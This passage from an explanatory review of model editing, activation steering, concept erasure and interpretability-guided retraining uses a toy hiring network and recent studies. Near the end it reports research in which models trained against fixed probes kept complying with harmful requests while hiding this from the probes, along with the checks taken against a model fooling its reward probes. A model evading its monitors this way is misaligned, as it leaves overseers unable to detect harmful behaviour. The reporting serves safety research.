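| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The protected value no longer changes, but the value of (0, 1) does, because that key was not on the list. Adding it would leave no allowed direction, so the edit would be impossible. Real models have thousands of dimensions and therefore more room, but their null space is still only approximate. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the preserved keys have almost no component along it.

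They tested the method by making 2,000 edits in a row to Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Afterwards the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9 percent of the edited facts, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. The right answer was still the more probable one for 67.9 percent of facts about closely related subjects, compared with 51.6 percent for MEMIT and 89.5 percent before any editing. The mathematical guarantee covers the keys in the sample, which evidently left out many of the related facts.

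### Thousands of edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a company that relied on editing would have to do it repeatedly. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. This table shows how often each model preferred the new answer:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
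|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models did about as well as random guessing between the old and new answers. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up, as it did in the matrix example. That would explain the drop but not GPT-J's almost complete recovery. They leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the test.

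Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The model became much worse at recognizing which requests it should refuse, and this ability declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. An employer who edited a language model to fix hiring mistakes could therefore weaken safeguards unrelated to hiring.

The method also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen2.5 3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, where the new answer was more likely than the old one less than half the time after 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for this. Phi-3 stores several weight matrices as one, so the method may have edited the wrong place, though Phi-3 could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones in this test even before editing.

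### Letting the model answer freely

Checking whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one is a weak test, because the model might still say something else. Many studies also use *teacher forcing*, in which the test supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens while the model predicts the later ones. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this keeps the model's own mistakes from affecting the rest of its answer. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", for example, the model gets credit for predicting "Coppola" even if it would have begun with a different first name.

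Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of test with one in which models wrote their own answers and decided when to stop. They used six methods to correct the models' wrong answers, making one edit at a time. Edits to Llama 2 7B succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent in earlier studies. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate across their experiments was about 10 percent.

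The average of 38.5 percent understates how well weight editing works, because two of the six methods, GRACE and WISE, add a separate memory to the model and leave the original weights alone. They scored 1 and 22 percent, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. On the same questions, ROME fell from 95.5 to 58.5 percent and MEMIT from 92.9 to 55.2. Both still fail on more than four questions in ten, which is too unreliable for a system that makes decisions about people.

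*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT drifted from the facts in paragraph-length text, and that the usual short tests hardly predicted this. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that MEMIT often fails when a name has several tokens in masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks instead of going from left to right, though a correction helps substantially. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues still described targeted repairs of this kind as "not yet fully practical".

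### Facts that depend on the edited one

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain should also place the world's tallest building in Spain. Researchers call these consequences *ripple effects*, and edited models often fail to reflect them.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to edit layer 5 of GPT-J, then asked questions that combine two facts. The results depended on which of the two they had edited:

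| Edited fact | Recalls the edited fact | Answers the two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| First step (which building is tallest) | 92.5% | 28.3% |
| Second step (where that building is) | 79.7% | 3.9% |

The order of the model's steps explains much of the difference. To answer where the tallest building is, the model must first identify the building, which takes several layers. By then it may already be past layer 5, where the edited location is stored. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised the second figure to 10.0 percent, but the model then recalled the edited fact itself only 28.1 percent of the time.

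He and colleagues also copied the edit into six layers, so that it would be available at different stages of the model's processing. Success rose to 39.8 percent when the edited fact was the second step, but fell slightly, to 23.3 percent, when it was the first. In a separate test of side effects, the share of related facts the model still got right fell sharply, from 76.3 to 17.0 percent. The prompts encouraged GPT-J to answer at once, so a model that writes out the intermediate step might do better.

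Developers can also edit the related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) did this for 200 sets of questions with two to four steps, and improved on the best earlier method by 9.4 percent on average. But the experiment supplied the list of other facts that had to change, which a developer would have to work out. The score measured only whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one.

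*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces a similar failure after fine-tuning to the form in which facts are stored. Training stores a fact as an answer for the model to give, but the second step of a question needs it as something to look up. When the researchers stored facts in the second form, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew. ROME also chooses the value it stores by making the model give the new answer, so its edits may fail for the same reason.

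## Changing activations while the model runs

Steering changes activations instead of weights, so it affects only the runs in which someone applies it. The developer has to find a direction in activation space that matches the property they want to change, then decide how to change activations along it.

### Finding a direction from two averages

The usual method uses two sets of inputs that differ in one property, such as résumés with men's names and the same résumés with women's names. The developer runs both sets, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

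v = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

Dividing v by its length gives the unit direction u. If the averages are (2, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), their difference v is (1.2, 1.6), its length is 2, and u is (0.6, 0.8).

Any other difference between the two sets also becomes part of the direction. If the developer runs each hiring application with and without an employment gap, the difference is (0, 1), which is exactly the effect of the gap. Suppose the developer instead compares real applicants, half of whom have a gap and all of whom hold the certificate. If h1 averages 6 for those with a gap and 8 for the rest, the averages are (6, 1) and (8, 0). Their difference, (−2, 1), mixes the effect of the gap with differences in skill and keywords.

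### Adding, removing and shifting

The component of an activation h along u is u·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, distinguish three operations:

- Adding a multiple of the direction: h + α·u
- Removing the component: h − (u·h)·u
- Shifting the component to a neutral value b: h − (u·h − b)·u

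The third is called *affine concept editing*. A common choice for b is the midpoint between the two groups' average components. In the example, the averages are 2 and 0, so b is 1.

For h = (5, 0), the component along u is 0.6·5 + 0.8·0 = 3, and the operations give:

| Operation | New activation | Component along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Add 2u | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Remove | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
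| Shift to b = 1 | (3.8, −1.6) | 1 |

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, so differences between applicants remain. Removing and shifting give every applicant the same component along the vector, which suits developers who want the model to ignore a property. Karvonen and Marks chose shifting for their experiments on race and gender in hiring.

### Why removal can do more damage

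Zero isn't necessarily neutral. In the example, zero is the average for set B, so removal makes every input look like it belongs to set B. If the two averages were 101 and 99, removal would move every activation by about 100 to erase a difference of 2, which could disrupt later layers just as zeroing a component can. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that removing a direction made one language model produce nonsense.

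In preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, removal worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the reason. Shifting kept the Gemma-3 models working, although the 12B version's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 73.2 to 69.5 percent.

Whether it is better to set units to zero or to their average activation depends on the network. In the image classifiers that *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) examined, setting groups of units to zero did less damage than setting them to their averages.

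Removal can make the hiring network much worse, as it does with the mixed direction (−2, 1). Removing that direction changes April's activations from (8, 1) to (2, 4) and her score from 5 to −10. Nobody passes, and more skill lowers an applicant's score. Shifting to the midpoint instead leaves the average score at 5.5, but April's score drops from 5 to 3.5 because her high h1 makes her look like someone without a gap.

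### Erasing a concept from linear classifiers

Removing one direction may not hide a protected attribute, because a new classifier can find traces of it along another. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until prediction is close to chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing just one direction, the difference between group averages, hid the attribute about as well as 35 of these rounds and disturbed the remaining information less.

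*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess if, and only if, all groups have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation. Under the usual convex measures of error, its error is at least as large as it would be if every member of the group had that average activation. If the averages are equal, the classifier can't use them to tell the groups apart.

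The LEACE method is the smallest edit of its kind that makes the averages equal, measured by the mean squared change. For two groups it can be written as:

h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)]·d

Here d is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain removal is the special case in which μ is zero and Σ is the identity matrix. Real activations rarely meet either condition, which helps explain why plain removal can do so much damage.

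In the hiring network, Σ reveals that h2 alone identifies who has a gap, so the formula simplifies to h′ = h − (h2 − 0.5)·(−2, 1). This table compares the edits:

| Edit | April's activations | April's score | Average score, gap / no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 1) | 5 | 3 / 8 |
| Removal | (2, 4) | −10 | −8 / −8 |
| Shift to the midpoint | (7.4, 1.3) | 3.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| LEACE | (9, 0.5) | 7.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 |

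LEACE removes the entire 5-point difference between the groups. Only 3 of those points came from the penalty for gaps and the other 2 from skill and keywords, so a developer who wanted to remove only the penalty would have removed too much. Ben's activations are the same as April's, so he also gets 7.5 and passes without the certificate.

The LEACE paper also tested the method on language models by erasing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, from the input to every layer. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. An older method, which neither preserves the overall average nor adjusts for correlations, raised it to 3.24. The model evidently uses part-of-speech information, but the older method would have greatly exaggerated how much.

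### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average activation and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, along some direction, three women have activations of 1, 1 and 1 and three men have 0, 0 and 3. Both averages are 1, so linear erasure would leave these activations unchanged. But a later neuron that computes max(0, activation − 1) gives 2 for one of the men and 0 for everyone else. If the activation were a score with a pass mark of 2, a third of the men and none of the women would pass, so a gap in selection rates can remain after erasure.

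Language models contain many such non-linear steps. *LEACE* erases a concept again at each layer to remove what reappears, but this guarantees protection only against linear classifiers. The paper conjectures that protecting against every non-linear method without destroying useful information is infeasible unless developers know in detail how the data arose.

Two groups' activations can have the same average overall but different averages among people who should get the same decision. Suppose half of each gender is capable of the job. Along some direction, capable women average 2 and other women average 0, while capable and other men both average 1. Women and men both average 1 overall, but a classifier could still tell capable women from capable men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls for a separate constraint within each set of people who should get the same decision.

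This may explain a result from the LEACE paper's test on short biographies. The researchers erased gender from the activations of BERT, the older language model, and used a classifier to predict people's professions from them. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 0.158. A developer who erases a protected attribute and then retrains later parts of the model has to measure fairness again.

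### Steering towards truthful answers

An early test of steering for accuracy came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with LLaMA-7B, one of Meta's first language models. Probes on its activations were about 40 percentage points better at identifying true answers than the model was at giving them, so it seemed to hold information that it didn't use. The method has four steps:

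1. Take questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and pair them with true and false answers.
2. Train a probe on the output of each attention head. The best one was right 83.3 percent of the time.
3. Select the 48 heads with the best probes. For each, compute the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones.
4. While the model writes, shift the output of each selected head by 15 standard deviations along its direction.

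The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything. When only 5 percent of the questions were used to find the directions, steering raised this score from 30.5 to 43.5 percent and truthfulness alone from 31.6 to 49.1 percent. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the combined score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

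In a separate comparison of directions, the difference between averages gave a combined score of 42.3 percent, the probe's own direction 34.8 percent and a random direction 31.2 percent. Steering all the heads gave only 35.4 percent. As Li and colleagues increased the strength, the combined score rose, then fell because strongly steered models more often declined to comment.

The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions. Steering based on 5 percent of the questions raised the share for which LLaMA-7B ranked a true answer first only from 25.7 to 25.9 percent. Directions from TruthfulQA also helped a little on a set of real Google queries, raising accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 percent. The study showed that a few hundred labelled answers were enough to change what a model wrote, but gave much weaker evidence that steering made the model better at recognizing the truth.

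### Reliability across prompts, layers and strengths

Later studies found that steering often works on average but fails in many individual cases. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of questions about a language model's behaviour and personality. The size of the effect varied from question to question, and steering was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Braun also reviews other work which found that steering sometimes pushed answers the wrong way and that strong steering made the text worse.

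Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, but none solved the problem. They produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour yet worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt also tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that results also depend on the dataset and the layer, and can get worse when the inputs change. Both studies look for ways to predict which directions will work.

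In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured in detail the effects of steering models to place things in different categories. For example, they subtracted a "part of France" direction from the activations for "Paris" and added a "part of Germany" direction. They counted an attempt as successful if the new category became more probable than the old one.

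On Llama 3.1 8B, their best method succeeded 56 percent of the time when they steered every layer. The success rate was 40 percent when they steered only layers 1–10, 4 percent for layers 12–21, and 0.2 percent for layers 21–30. By the later layers, the model may already have passed on the information about Paris that it needs to answer. The 56 percent came from multiple-choice prompts. When the model instead completed sentences such as "Paris is part of", the average success rate was about 80 percent.

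A model can succeed by this measure without giving the new answer. In a related test with several answer choices, the new category ranked first in only 31 percent of cases, up from 1 percent before steering. In 86 percent of the 2,635 cases where steering failed in the study's tests of linked facts, the model's top answer stayed the same. Such failures do little harm by themselves, but a developer who assumed that the steering had worked would be relying on an uncorrected model.

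### Intended effects and side effects

Sakata and colleagues also applied each edit to something it should not affect. With the edit from France to Germany, for instance, this could be a city in a third country that the model had placed correctly. The side effect is the share of these answers that became wrong:

| How the direction was found | Intended change succeeded | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
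| Average activation for each category | 16% | 6% |
| Linear classifier | 35% | 19% |
| Learned map from each item to its category | 56% | 21% |

The first method has few side effects mainly because it has little effect overall. Replacing the classifier with the learned map raised success by 21 points and side effects by only 2, so developers can improve this trade-off by finding better directions. But even the best method made one in five correct answers about closely related things wrong, and the test did not cover the model's other abilities.

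Steering carried over to some facts that depend on the changed one, which many weight edits fail to do. When the researchers steered only a place's country, moving it to one on another continent, the model preferred the new country to the old one in 30 percent of cases and the new continent to the old one in 63 percent. When the new country was on the same continent as the old one, the model still named the right continent 85 percent of the time.

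### From reading explanations to testing them

People who debug models may also use steering to check an explanation. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight machine-learning researchers and engineers did this, only one of whom had used steering before. In sessions of about 40 minutes, each investigated two faults in versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The first was that words written in a picture overrode the object it showed. The other was a gender bias, in which replacing a man in a picture with a woman shifted the model's job predictions towards lower-status jobs.

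Participants first saw only which features had contributed to a prediction, with example images for each feature. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, and each feature's contribution score was its activation multiplied by its gradient. Participants then got a slider for each feature that let them switch it off, leave it unchanged or double it, and they could rerun the prediction.

All eight participants corrected both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the written words and 1.5 for the gender bias. One fixed the written-word fault in four attempts without recognizing what was wrong. Seven switched off features they suspected, while only two tried strengthening the right ones. When participants had only the scores, they guessed at connections between features and errors. Once they could steer, all eight tested cause and effect at least once, and six based their trust in the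 explanations on how the model responded.

The study supports steering as a way to test ideas about a model, but it is small and the faults were easy to see. All participants used the sliders second, so practice may explain part of the change. They also corrected the model only on individual pictures, not as a whole. Three pointed out that such a fix might not generalize, three worried about effects on other features, and one asked for a score showing whether a local fix was worth its global effects. Labarta and colleagues found that only one participant correctly understood what the slider did, and several thought it changed the model's weights.

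### Steering compared with weight edits

A developer can turn steering off at any time, adjust its strength, or use it only for certain requests, such as those about job applications. To undo a weight edit, the developer needs a copy of the old weights or a record of the change. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches and rate weight updates as stronger and more lasting, with fewer side effects, but say they take more resources to produce. They consider steering to need few resources but to be more sensitive to the wording of prompts.

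Steering adds a little computation to every run, though adding a fixed vector at each layer takes almost none. Access is often a bigger obstacle. The software that runs the model has to change the activations every time, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't steer it unless the company offers steering. An employer that runs its own hiring model can steer it, but the old behaviour returns if the employer moves the model to another server without the steering code. A weight edit, by contrast, is saved in the model's file, which ordinary software can run.

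Developers can sometimes turn steering into a weight edit. The shift in inference-time intervention is the same for every input, so Li and colleagues could add it permanently to the model's *bias terms*, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. Developers then need no extra computation or access to activations when the model runs, but they can no longer steer only some requests. They can also remove a direction permanently. In the hiring network, setting both weights into h2 to zero has the same effect as removing the component along (0, 1).

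## Retraining with guidance from the model's internals

Developers who edit weights or steer activations have to work out the change themselves. In further training, gradient descent computes the change from examples, but it may fit them in an unwanted way, such as by giving April more points for her keyword while keeping the penalty for her employment gap. Developers can use knowledge of the model's internals to guide training by choosing which weights may change, penalizing reliance on a feature they have located, or using a signal from inside the model as a reward.

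Suppose the developer retrains the hiring network on April's application with a target score of 8, and allows only one weight to change, the weight w from employment gap to h2. April's score is 8 − 3w, so training moves w to 0. Ben's score stays at 5 because he has no gap.

Choosing the wrong weights to retrain can prevent a good result. If training can change only the weights from h1 and h2 into the score, April and Ben will always get the same score, because their activations are identical. With targets of 8 for April and 5 for Ben, training would bring both scores to 6.5, and Ben would pass without the certificate.

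### Retraining only the last layer

Much of the work on guided retraining concerns image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), a 2023 method, assumes that the classifier has learned the valid feature as well as the shortcut, but that its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. The developer therefore retrains only that layer, using a small training set with the same number of examples from each group so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

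This can work only if the earlier layers keep the two features apart, which h2 does not do for the gap and the certificate.

### Projecting out or penalizing a shortcut

Two other methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, start by finding a direction for the shortcut in one layer's activations. One way to find it is to take the difference between the average activations of images with and without the shortcut. The images should all come from one class, such as horses, or the direction will also reflect differences between horses and other animals.

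P-ClArC then shifts every image's activations along this direction to the average for images without the shortcut. This is the same operation used in steering, built into the network as an extra layer. The developer can also retrain the layers after this one, but must freeze the earlier layers, since they might otherwise learn to represent the shortcut along a different direction.

The choice of layer affects who benefits. Shifting everyone's h2 to 0 would let Ben pass too, while shifting the employment gap to 0 in the input would help only April.

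RR-ClArC adds a penalty to the training objective instead:

objective = prediction error + λ·(gradient · v)²

Here v is the shortcut's direction, and the gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the activations. The penalty is large if moving along v changes the output a lot. In the hiring network, the gradient of the score with respect to (h1, h2) is (1, −3). Its dot product with the direction (0, 1) is −3, so the penalty is 9λ. Changing h2's weight in the score to −1 would reduce the penalty to λ but also weaken the certificate requirement. The developer chooses λ to balance the penalty against accuracy.

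### Creating the missing examples

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) changes the training data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe these steps:

1. An image generator alters a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, judges whether the correct answer has changed too.
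3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

In a hiring version, the generator might start with a capable applicant who has skill 8, the certificate, no matching keywords and no employment gap. Her score is 8. Adding a gap lowers it to 5, so she fails, but a teacher would still label her capable. Her altered application becomes an example of a capable person with an employment gap, the kind of case the training data lacked.

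The teacher's knowledge is essential. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that answered at random, accuracy fell to chance. The image generator also matters, since one older generator produced no improvement on two of the three datasets in their test.

### Five datasets with very few counterexamples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these four methods with Group DRO, which retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors. They used a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on five datasets:

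- **Squares:** the classifier judges the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** it judges whether a person is smiling, and the shortcut is how bold a watermark is.
- **Blond:** it judges whether a person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** it looks for breast cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals.
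- **Follicles:** it judges the growth stage of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size.

The first four datasets had two versions each. In one, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98 percent of the images in each class and failed for the rest, which formed a rare group. In the other, only one class had a rare group. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing between models. A rare group had just eight training images and two validation images. Follicles was less extreme, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

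This table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, on test images. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels, which record each image's class and whether the shortcut is present.

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
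| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, two rare groups | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, one rare group | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
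| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

Delzer and Bender's main measure was average group accuracy, which counts every group equally. Across the nine tests, it averaged 64.7 percent before any repair, 68.8 with DFR, 71.3 with Group DRO, 75.2 with P-ClArC, 78.9 with RR-ClArC and 84.1 with CFKD. CFKD came first in six tests and second in two. The three methods based on explanations (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) did better overall than the two that only rebalance or reweight the data.

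CFKD failed on the version of Camelyon17 with one rare group, where it left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered the worst group's accuracy. The altered tissue images looked plausible to the researchers, who lacked the medical expertise to tell what had gone wrong.

The experiment put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images that the classifier has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused the original training images so that every method had the same data. On most datasets, this left DFR with 32 images, and the classifier already got most or all of them right, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 372 images, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5 to 82.7 percent, only 1.2 points below CFKD.

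CFKD had an advantage over the others because its teacher was a second model that the researchers had trained on balanced data, as a substitute for a human expert. A person would have had to judge about 4,000 images per dataset, four altered versions of each training and validation image. Delzer and Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

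Every method in the comparison except CFKD needs group labels. An employer could easily get them for employment gaps, which appear in the applications, but might have no record of applicants' gender. No labels exist for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters relevance maps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. Neither version of Blond was among them, because SpRAy often grouped its faces by background colour instead of gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most groups by hand on plots, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. Even then, in one version of Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images assigned to a rare group belonged there.

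Average group accuracy usually fell with these labels. RR-ClArC had the largest drops in some cases, including on Follicles, where its accuracy fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, below the unrepaired classifier's 72.5 percent. Group DRO's accuracy fell less on average.

Developers also need group labels to choose between repaired models. Two validation images per rare group are too few for this, since one lucky answer changes the group's accuracy by 50 points. On the version of Blond with one rare group, P-ClArC worked best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but best on the test images when applied after the sixth.

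Wrong labels make choosing a model even harder. With SpRAy's labels for Smiling, the chosen RR-ClArC model reached only 57.0 percent, but another of the 20 best candidates did about as well on the test images as the best model trained with true labels. The shortcut's direction was evidently good enough, but the researchers chose the wrong model because validation images were mislabelled.

### Repairing the data instead of the component

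CFKD's success weakens the case for locating a shortcut inside a model before removing it. In this comparison, DFR and CFKD both retrained only the last layer. On Squares with two rare groups, DFR reached an average group accuracy of 52.1 percent and CFKD reached 94.5 percent. The earlier layers must already have represented the valid feature well enough, so DFR's main problem there was the data it used, not which weights it retrained.

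CFKD still uses knowledge of the model, because the generator searches for changes that alter the model's answers. This shows what the model relies on, but not which component is responsible. CFKD can work even when a rare group has no training images, which the other methods can't handle. Its advantage may be smaller for models that already have good general features. When Bender and colleagues retrained a single layer on top of UNI, a large model trained on tissue images, CFKD reached 75.2 percent on Camelyon17 and DFR reached 73.6 percent.

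Schnake and colleagues repaired data differently, using DictXAI, their method for tracing decisions to patterns in the input. They added one of three watermarks to every handwritten 6 in a training set, so that a classifier could recognize a 6 by its watermark. They then removed from the training images the patterns whose relevance overlapped most with the watermark, and retrained the classifier. On test images with watermarks spread evenly across all digits, the best results were within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of a model trained on clean images.

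The experiment made the task easier by supplying the exact location of each watermark, and handwritten digits are much simpler than résumés or tissue images. But it illustrates a practical advantage of repairing data, since new models trained on the repaired data do not relearn the shortcut. An employer that repaired only the weights of its hiring model might have to repeat the repair after every retraining.

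Developers can't always repair the data. They may not have the training set, or they may have no way to remove the shortcut or generate convincing examples without it. Repairing the model's internals is then more attractive, and P-ClArC is quick to try. Finding the direction took seconds, retraining usually took a minute or two, and the method improved average group accuracy in all nine tests. These results come from small image classifiers with two classes and one known shortcut, so the methods might rank differently for a hiring system.

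### Rewarding corrections with probes

Language models *hallucinate*, meaning they state false claims as facts. Checking every claim during training is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on a model's activations as a cheaper source of feedback. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers.

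To train the probes, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extract about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and check them with web searches. It found 23 percent of them unsupported. Gemma then had to keep, retract or correct each of these claims, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. At first, only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew it.

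From these data, the researchers trained four probes. One finds claims in the text, another estimates whether each claim is false, and the other two grade retractions and corrections. They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely:

1. Gemma answers a question, and the probes flag claims that are probably false.
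2. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 responses that stand by it, retract it or correct it.
3. A probe estimates the probability that each retraction or correction succeeds.
4. That probability becomes the reward, unless Gemma itself, acting as a judge, finds the response unreadable, vague or mislabelled.
5. Training favours responses that score above the average for the same claim.

A correction could earn a reward of up to 0.95 but a retraction only about 0.62, because retractions are easier and the researchers preferred corrections. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,000.

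In use, the system can also generate 32 responses to a flagged claim and pick one, a technique called *best-of-32 sampling*. It takes the most common choice between standing by the claim, retracting it and correcting it, then uses the version that the probe rates highest. With this technique, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. The study's figures, averaged over three training runs, show where the reduction came from:

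| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections left in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part came from leaving corrections and retractions in the answer while the model was still writing it. After correcting itself, the model made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. It also made slightly fewer claims overall, about 59 per answer instead of 64. The last 13 points are false claims that the model later corrected or withdrew, minus true claims that it wrongly changed or withdrew.

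The trained weights alone therefore account for only a small part of the 58 percent reduction. The original model already had about 31 percent fewer hallucinations when the same probes flagged its claims and its own corrections stayed in the text. Training still helped considerably, and more than ordinary fine-tuning did. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemma on the graded responses, the full system had 39 percent fewer hallucinations, and the model on its own hallucinated as much as before.

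Using the probes to choose among 256 of Gemma's responses resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the flagged claims than using Gemma's own ratings of those responses from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from its ratings.

### Training a model against its own probes

Training a model against a probe can leave its behaviour unchanged. Suppose the developer trains the hiring network so that a probe can't find employment gaps in h2. The network could instead encode the gap in a new neuron, h3, with a weight of −3 into the score. The probe on h2 would no longer find the gap, but April's score would still be 5.

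*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models. When the researchers kept the probes fixed during training, the training error could fall to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests. Newly trained probes could still detect the harmfulness, so the information was still in the model, but the old probes could no longer detect it.

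Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text that the trained model had written. The trained model couldn't earn rewards by rearranging its own activations, since the probes never saw them. It could still have learned to write text that fooled the probes, so the researchers made several checks:

- Gemini, and not the probes, counted the remaining false claims. The researchers also checked more than 500 examples from the grading process by hand.
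- The reward probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.
- Without corrections in the text, the trained model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer.
- Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9 percent of the time, which is close to an even split.
- Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed similar. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

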